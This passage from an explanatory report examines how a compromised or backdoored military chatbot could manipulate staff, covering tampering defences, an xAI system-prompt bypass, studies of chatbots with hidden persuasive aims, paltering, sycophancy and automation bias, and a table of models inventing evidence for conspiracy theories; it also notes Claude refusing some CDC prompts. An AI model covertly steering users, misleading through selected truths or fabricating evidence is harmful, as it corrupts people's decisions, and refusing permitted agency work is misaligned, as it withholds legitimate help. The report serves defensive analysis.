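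The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand, and Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed in April against an earlier, temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Michigan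 Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling too.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A 2025 incident supports this argument. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody suggested malice, but the vendor's ordinary choices had still affected what a government office could do.

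Judging by the facts in the case, a hostile state that controlled someone inside a vendor would probably find it hard to manipulate an officer through the model. The state would have to wait for a new version and get its change past the department's testers. After that, it could not see the officer's questions or correct a mistake in the model. This evidence concerns Anthropic's arrangements, though, and a vendor that also runs the cloud where its model operates may have more access.

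The department's testing is also a limited barrier. Its evaluators give each new model prompts that imitate real use and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. That should catch a model that has become generally worse or more biased, but not one that misbehaves only on a cue the evaluators never try. The Pentagon could have made this argument in its defence, but the record contained nothing on why its tests might fail. The argument would have applied equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which Hegseth wants staff to have within 30 days of each public release.

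### Signatures, checksums and logs

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight among billions produces a different code, so a technician can detect tampering by comparing the code of an installed model with the one the developer published. But an intruder who can replace the model might also be able to replace the published code. Developers can guard against this by signing the file with a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check.

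These checks suit language models well because a delivered model is not supposed to change, so any difference is a reason to stop using the file. They would catch an altered copy on a government server, or a download that somebody modified after the original developer signed it. The server should repeat the check every time it loads the model, since an intruder could alter the file after installation.

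As with a signed dataset, a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, not that the model was sound then. If a disloyal employee had already put a backdoor in the weights, the model would still pass every later signature check.

The department could add its own signature once its testers had finished, and set its servers to load only models that carry it. Staff would then be using exactly the model that the testers examined. This would do much to meet the White House's demand that nobody materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. But it wouldn't protect against problems the tests missed, and a signature on the weights doesn't cover the serving software or the system prompt, which need their own signatures.

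System prompts are harder to protect because people have legitimate reasons to edit them often. The usual safeguard is to require a second person's approval. Someone bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025, so the requirement has to be built into the software, so that a server rejects any prompt that lacks two approvals. An administrator who can turn that check off can still change the prompt alone.

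Logs record who changed a prompt and when, but they help only if somebody reads them promptly and the people they cover cannot edit them. xAI could give the approximate time of the change to Grok, which suggests that it had some record, but users had been seeing the results for hours by the time it explained the change. Afterward, xAI said it would set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders look for suspicious changes. Publication did not prevent the trouble in July, because reading an instruction doesn't show how a model will respond to it.

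Two-person approval would be impractical for the custom assistants that staff build for one another on GenAI.mil, because there could be thousands. A simpler safeguard would be to show users an assistant's instructions, who last edited them, and when. The officer could then see that a colleague had added a line about reliable suppliers the week before the contracts were due for renewal.

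## How far a chatbot can change what people believe and choose

An attacker who controls the logistics officer's chatbot still has to change what the officer believes or does. Researchers have measured how much chatbots influence ordinary people, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, a chatbot with a hidden aim redirected more than a quarter of people's choices, while in a 2026 experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion influenced hardly anyone. The main reason seems to be that a chatbot has much more influence when its user has asked about a subject than when it has to bring the subject up itself.

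### Open argument about politics

The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. Participants moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

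Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted people's views 41% and 52% more, respectively, than a 200-word text did, though the text alone still shifted them by about 7 points. The officer's one-page summary is closer to the text than to a conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then looked for what makes a model more persuasive. Larger models did slightly better, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Instructions could help more. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

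Extra training made even a small model persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's mind most. When a Llama model with 8 billion weights used these predictions to choose its replies, it shifted people's views by about 9 points instead of about 6, which at least matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An intelligence service could therefore build a strong persuader without a leading laboratory's help, although it would still need to get the officer to interact with it.

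The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, and 78% of the time under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would move people 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy may be a side effect, though, because when the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

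*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than a group of human experts that included four world debating champions. Opinions about famous people may be harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

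### Arguing for something false

If facts are what persuade people, a chatbot might be better at correcting errors than at spreading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

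The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The ordinary version gave similar results, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. On average, the model was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth, although arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, participants' trust in AI rose slightly more after a conversation that promoted the theory than after one that debunked it.

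When a short addition to the system prompt instructed ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank sharply, to 4.6 points, while arguments against a theory worked about as well as before. An attacker who can edit the system prompt would delete that instruction, but one who can only hide a passage in a supplier's report would have to overcome it.

But Costello and colleagues point out that a model can mislead by selecting true statements that imply a false conclusion, which they call paltering. If the officer's summary mentioned the port strike but not the late deliveries that the strike can't explain, a fact-checker would find no false statements in it.

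The last experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers gave them permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the models had instructions to promote the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
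| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead. Among the three models that usually complied, the one that made the most false claims persuaded people least. This fits the earlier finding that making up claims adds little, but three models are too few to prove it. The table probably overstates how much a model's own refusal would protect the officer, because a model can recognise a famous conspiracy theory from its training, but not a false statement about a maker of truck parts.

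Corrections worked very well in the first experiment. The researchers told the misled participants what had happened and gave them a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, after which their belief was 5.8 points lower than where it had started. This is encouraging for anyone who has to correct false beliefs after an attack, but these corrections came within minutes, and corrections after a real attack could come only once somebody had discovered it.

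### Chatbots with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed decisions with a GPT-4o chatbot. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot had instructions to serve the user's interests, and another had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option.

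On the emotional problems, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative version, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. Some people change their minds for the worse even after neutral advice, so the effect of the hidden aim is the difference between the groups:

42.3 − 12.8 = 29.5 per hundred decisions.

If a hundred users each faced one such decision, about 30 more would shift to a harmful option with the manipulative chatbot than with the neutral one. This estimate comes from a small sample, in which users shifted to a harmful option in 47 of 111 decisions with the manipulative chatbot and 15 of 117 with the neutral one. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and probably wider because each participant made three of the decisions.

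Some of those shifts were from one harmful option to another, but the effect is nearly the same when measured by final choices. About 63% of decisions ended on a harmful option with the manipulative version and 34% with the neutral one. The effect on purchases was similar in size, although figures in the paper's results section give a difference of 33.1 per hundred and those in its abstract give 26.5.

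A third version of the chatbot was also given a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt. It shifted no more decisions than the version with only a hidden aim, so an attacker might not need expertise in manipulation. Of the people who discussed emotional problems with the simpler version, 86% called it helpful and only 8% mentioned signs of influence, although the researchers did not ask them directly whether they had noticed any.

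In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger test at Google DeepMind, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison was also harder for the chatbot, because the control group read information cards with the same slant. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information.

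In the finance test, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among people whose first choice was the opposite of the one the researchers were promoting, 153 of 435 switched after reading the cards (35%). Of those who talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone, 314 of 504 switched (62%). When the researchers also told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, 327 of 502 switched (65%), which is not clearly different from the result without that instruction. In conversations about public policy, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success.

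The results depended heavily on the subject. For public policy, the chatbot with a hidden goal switched 14 more people per hundred than the cards did, but for health supplements it did no better than the cards. Choosing a supplier is probably more like choosing a fund than choosing a supplement, but Akbulut and colleagues warn against applying results from one field to another.

People's actions changed less than what they said. In the finance test, 60% of those who talked to the chatbot with a hidden goal staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the health test, there was no detectable effect on spending. But actions don't always change less than beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage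 points, and that a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on signing. An officer might therefore sign a recommendation without forming much of an opinion about the supplier.

In the experiment most like the officer's decision, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a real e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote, without telling the participants. Among people using a search engine that listed those books near the top, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. Among people talking to a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one.

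A spy would want the chatbot to be subtler than that. When it was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7% of participants chose a promoted book, 18 percentage points more than with the search engine. Concealment cut the effect by about half, but only 14.6% of those participants reported any bias. A fourth group received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books, yet 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than when the chatbot promoted books without concealment or labels. Warnings may do more against political argument. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found across two experiments with 3,208 people that short warnings made the AI's political arguments less persuasive.

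### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The researchers chose the subject of the conversation in all of these hidden-aim experiments, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let users choose it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups.

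For the next eight weeks, one group had a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). It could do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per session. Everyone else had an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

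The covert version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions are spread. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, to about the 64th percentile. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed 21 votes in a hundred and the covert version about one, too few to distinguish from none. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert version's effect was building up.

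Lack of opportunity was part of the problem. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument, but only a third had done so after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and 40% still never came across it. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations,

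which is still very small. A passing mention in two or three conversations over eight weeks is weak persuasion even when it gets through.

A side experiment in the same project shows how much the choice of subject matters. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some used a version instructed to present social media favourably, and their opinions moved 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations.

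An attacker's chance of success therefore depends a lot on the aim. To wear down a headquarters' trust in an ally, a compromised chatbot would have to bring up the ally in conversations about routine matters such as leave forms and spare parts. It would rarely have an opening to do so, and people might notice if it forced the subject. An intelligence analyst who covers that ally is a much easier target, because the analyst raises the subject every day. The officer's contract decision is easy to influence for the same reason, since the officer has to ask about the twelve suppliers to choose between them.

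### Slanted help with writing

Military staff also use chatbots to draft documents, and a drafting tool can influence its user without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The slant affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their own answers in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of such assistants, notes that writers are often unaware of these effects.

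*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) similarly found that when Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a model before making decisions about them, the model's left or right lean influenced what they decided. The participants did not know that the model might be biased.

Slanted text can also affect people who have never used the chatbot. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without ordinary AI help, then showed them to 11,091 readers. Writers seemed more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of the distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. In a further test, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and the AI's writing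 was more persuasive when it distorted more.

Nobody had given those models a hidden aim. If someone gave the officer's chatbot one, the commander would receive a slanted recommendation under the officer's name and would probably judge it by what they know of the officer.

### What months of questions add

If a workplace chatbot has a memory, an attacker could try to use months of stored questions to tailor arguments to one person.

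There is some evidence that tailoring messages to the recipient makes them more persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, given demographic information about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters in about two thirds of trials. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), messages that match a recipient's personality or values can also do better than generic ones. But comparing a human with an AI that has personal data can't show how much the data helped, because the AI might have won without it.

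The evidence against a large effect from tailoring is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring. All three used people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and two also used facts such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), tailoring at first looked like the most effective strategy, but it lost that advantage in a fourth experiment, which included a control group without tailoring. The paper suggests that results conflict partly because researchers use personal information in such different ways.

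However, a workplace chatbot could learn much more about a user in six months than a few facts and a stated opinion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. A long memory might make a chatbot more persuasive by building trust more than by improving its arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which users were more likely to see an AI as a friend, and less likely to see it as a tool, when it had access to their earlier chats.

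Covert persuasion achieved little in the eight-week campaign, however, even though average trust in the new chatbot rose during the first month. Participants who already used another chatbot had also supplied its summary of their preferences, but every group had this personalisation, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

The officer's stored questions would probably help an attacker more in deciding when to mislead the officer than in wording an argument. They might show which contracts are due for renewal, when the recommendation has to be ready, and whether the officer normally asks for page references. None of these experiments measured how much that information would help an attacker, but it could help considerably, because people would have far fewer chances to notice a chatbot that distorted only the few answers that mattered.

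### Which doubts apply to a work tool

Most of these participants were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may not sit through long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey, and the eight-week experiment suggests they are right. This is a strong reason to doubt that an adversary could change a soldier's politics through a work tool. It gives little reason to doubt manipulation on the user's own work, because an officer researching suppliers, for example, is also paid to read about them.

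A better objection is that the participants had little reason to care. In the book experiment, roughly two thirds of them gave up the book they had chosen for a dollar. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical purchases with no brand names, and Google DeepMind's researchers invented the funds and the supplements. People who know nothing about the options and lose nothing by a bad choice have every reason to follow advice. An officer who has dealt with the late supplier for years, and must defend the recommendation to a commander, is in a different position. The laboratory figures are therefore probably too high for important decisions about familiar things. They may be closer to the truth for a small contract with a company the officer has never heard of. (Whether military training makes people more resistant is a separate question.)

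In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. A department that tells its staff to use chatbots every day may increase both their trust and their experience, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Most of the conversations were short, which could make the results too low as well as too high. Velez and colleagues found no build-up over eight weeks, but their users rarely came across the argument. Nobody in these studies tested what happens when someone asks about the same subject every day for months and gets a slightly slanted answer each time. An analyst with a compromised chatbot would be in exactly that situation. (Delusions linked to long chatbot use raise different questions from persuasion.)

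The effects also fade. More than half of the shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment had disappeared after a month, and about 40% of the shift on social media had disappeared after three weeks. An attacker who wanted to change beliefs for good would have to keep repeating the message, but fading matters much less when the target is a recommendation due within days.

The strongest reason to doubt that a chatbot could mislead the officer is that the officer has other sources of information. In Google DeepMind's policy test, participants could not leave the browser window to check anything. The officer can check with colleagues, delivery records and the original twelve reports, and the conspiracy experiments show how quickly good information can undo a false belief. But these sources protect the officer only if the officer consults them directly. If the same chatbot searches the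 delivery records and summarises the colleagues' emails, its answers are not an independent check.

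## Whether trained soldiers and analysts would resist

The persuasion experiments tested members of the public, but the logistics officer has had military training and an intelligence analyst has spent years learning to doubt sources. There is little research on how such people treat a machine's advice. The existing research suggests that military training helps when staff can check the advice themselves, but there is much less evidence about advice that is hard to check.

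### Advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can make people act on wrong advice, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who reads a slanted summary might renew a bad contract because the summary makes it look good, or never ask about late deliveries because the summary leaves them out.

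Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI, based on their knowledge, experience and how much they had heard about it.

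People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The study also didn't assign people's backgrounds at random, so it doesn't show that teaching someone about AI would change how much they rely on it.

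A harder task produced much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

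When the robot disagreed with them, participants in a laboratory experiment with 135 people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants still reversed 65.1% of the time when a plain version of the robot gave its verdicts in a text box, much as a chatbot would.

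Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting. Participants were unsure of their first answers and could not check them because the symbol was gone. Those who felt more confident at the start were more likely to keep their answers. Like the persuasion experiments, this one is therefore a better guide to unfamiliar topics than to familiar ones.

### Cadets, officers and analysts

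In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, including the cadets' better scores in practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%), the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. These rates are more useful for judging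 an attack because they show how often a false recommendation works.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is probably far too high. The analysis covers 516 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the total of about 524 (236 × 5 × 4/9) that the cadets should have had. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to count cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected the advice. A true rate of 45% would be a serious problem, because distrust of machines can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a combat system that had identified the plane correctly.

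The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but cadets are not serving officers. The public answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets answered in 2025, so the gap might reflect three years of experience with chatbots as well as military training.

The cadets' good judgement might also help an attacker, because they trusted the adviser more when they thought it was well tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they believed it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. The public made almost no such distinction. A compromised chatbot on GenAI.mil would come with the department's authorisation and the defense secretary's endorsement, which could lead soldiers to trust it in the same way.

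Other studies of military and intelligence work address different questions. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people 50 news articles and asked them to assess a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, about which governments had given conflicting accounts. Under time pressure, those with an AI tool that searched and summarised the articles produced better assessments. They were no more confident in their sources than the others. The tool had not been compromised, so the experiment shows why analysts would want such a tool, but not whether they would resist a compromised one.

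*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI, but what officers say in a survey may not match how they behave at work. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, found that no participant who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These accounts are also weak evidence, because people often don't notice what has influenced them. Neither study gave serving officers or analysts a chatbot that someone was using to manipulate them.

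### Letting the chatbot do the thinking

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the Wharton study of "cognitive surrender", used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others.

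People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This exaggerates its influence, because many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. A better estimate starts from the drop in accuracy, 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points. That drop is an average over all the puzzles with a wrong chatbot, but people opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If it affected only those answers, its effect each time someone consulted it was

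14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

For every 100 times people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they got about 27 answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right, which is a large effect. Washington Technology reported that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the experiments don't show this.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as those without a time limit (72.3% and 74.6%), so the Friday deadline might not make the officer more likely to follow wrong advice. But it could still lead to more mistakes, because the time limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot.

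In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others. The officer has much stronger reasons to get a contract right, but may not find out about a mistake until the parts fail to arrive months later. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, their results can't show how much payment alone would have helped.

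Some people were much more vulnerable than others. In the first experiment, each one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, while people who did better on a reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that the people most eager to use AI may also be the least likely to question it, which is worrying for a platform with so many daily users. But in the conspiracy experiments, frequent users were harder to sway, so heavy use alone doesn't identify the easiest targets.

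### Answers that agree with the user

Chatbots can also mislead through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this at Princeton with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. They told a chatbot their guess, saw three more numbers that fitted the rule, and guessed again. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but it was easy to assume they had to go up by two. If a chatbot responds to that guess with 8, 10, 12, it seems to confirm the guess, but those numbers fit the real rule as well.

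Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sets of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random sets. Most people in both groups failed, but those with the random sets were much more likely to realise they didn't know the answer. The task took about five minutes and had no consequences for the participants, so the effect could be different in real work.

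Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person who believes that the examples are a fair sample. Suppose the officer thinks the late supplier is equally likely to be reliable, delivering on time 90% of the time, or unreliable, managing only 60%. Each on-time delivery, if it comes from a random sample, multiplies the odds that the supplier is reliable by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Five of them multiply the odds by

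1.5^5 ≈ 7.6,

which raises the officer's belief from 50% to about 88%. But if the chatbot picked those five because they were on time, they are worth almost nothing, since an unreliable supplier with a long record would have five on-time deliveries too. The officer has reasoned correctly from true facts and still reached an unjustified conclusion.

An ordinary sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with its user, but a compromised one would promote what the attacker wants. Manipulation is easiest when the user already favors the same outcome. If the officer already likes the late supplier, a small push may be enough, and the officer has little reason to find the answer odd.

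Senior officers may be at particular risk because few people around them are willing to disagree. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke calls the chatbot an always-available "yes man". He quotes the top US Army officer in Korea, who told a conference that "Chat and I are really close lately". Burke's article is an opinion piece and does not show that any general has made a worse decision because of a chatbot.

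### What this means for an attacker

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose what the machine would say, and nobody broke into a system. They assumed the first two conditions for an attack, access and control, and measured the third, whether people change what they think or do. The results therefore can't show whether an attack on a military chatbot would succeed, or whether an outsider could make GenAI.mil praise the late supplier.

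However, the habits that let an innocent mistake through would also let a planted one through, and a real attacker's errors might be harder to detect than the experimenters' were. The Wharton chatbot was wrong about half the time, which staff would notice quickly in daily work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An attacker could therefore exploit staff's trust in the chatbot by altering very few of its answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also warns that fluent, persuasive language may make automation bias worse. The aircraft experiments did not test this, because their advisers only identified a plane as friendly or hostile.

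### Colleagues, methods and rules

Organisations don't rely only on one person's alertness. McMahon (2024), a US intelligence analyst, compares AI with the standards that American analysts must follow. One standard requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, but a chatbot's summary can easily mix the two. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate. For the officer, that would mean finding the report a sentence came from and reading the original page.

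Checking a second source, such as the army's own delivery records, helps only if the attacker doesn't also influence that source. A trade article that repeats the supplier's press release is not an independent check.

Structured analytic methods make analysts set out their reasoning in a fixed way. One common method is to list several explanations and look for evidence against each, which should counteract a chatbot that keeps confirming the first guess. The Princeton experiment gives this some support. In it, 14.1% of people found the rule when the chatbot was instructed to offer examples that contradicted their guesses, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary version. But random examples worked even better. The officer might therefore learn more from reading a few random delivery records than from asking the chatbot for counterarguments, especially since a compromised chatbot could supply weak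 ones.

Review by colleagues may be the best of these protections, provided that the reviewers work independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a one-half chance of catching a slanted summary. If they check it separately, all three miss it with probability

(1/2)^3 = 1/8, or 12.5%.

Now suppose that half the time all three check the summary by asking the same compromised chatbot, which always approves it. The chance that they all miss it becomes

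1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, or about 56%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how little it helps to add reviewers who share a source of error. The problem could easily arise at the Pentagon, where, according to one official, staff have to run every product through AI at least once.

Pressure to save time could also weaken review. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP, advises managers to automate parts of analysts' work and cites review as a process with a lot of human redundancy. Some of that redundancy is surely waste, but two people who read the same sources separately can catch a slanted summary that one person and a chatbot would miss.

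Rules about who makes the final decision offer less protection than they seem to. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments told participants that the final decision was theirs, yet they reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. Requiring a named officer to sign every contract makes that officer accountable, but the officer can still sign after reading only the summary. Requiring the officer to open the original report and record the delivery dates before signing would be more useful. Procedures can also make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues warn that if an organisation tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is at fault, not an individual's automation bias.

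### Warnings, labels and training

Training can teach people to recognise manipulation without making them better at resisting it. In 2024, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested a 30-minute lesson on spotting AI-generated images with 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts identified 72% of images correctly before the lesson and about 81% after it, although with so few people the true gain could be from 3 to 15 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from real images, which the analysts had too often dismissed as fake, and a hostile state can benefit from making analysts doubt genuine evidence. But the lesson worked by pointing out visible patterns in pictures, and a slanted summary may contain nothing similar. The experiment also measured only detection, not whether the images changed the analysts' conclusions.

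Knowing about an influence does not always reduce its effect. In the book experiment, shoppers saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels identifying the books the chatbot was promoting, and most still chose one. Holbrook and colleagues' robot said that it could be wrong. The study had no comparison group without that admission, so it may have reduced the robot's influence a little, but clearly not enough. Warnings worked better against AI's political arguments, perhaps because people already have their own opinions about politics.

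Explanations from the AI seem to be a poor safeguard. In an experiment in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI's predictions to help them judge strangers' incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a written analysis from a language model did not significantly change how often they accepted wrong predictions. An attacker who compromised a chatbot could also slant its explanations.

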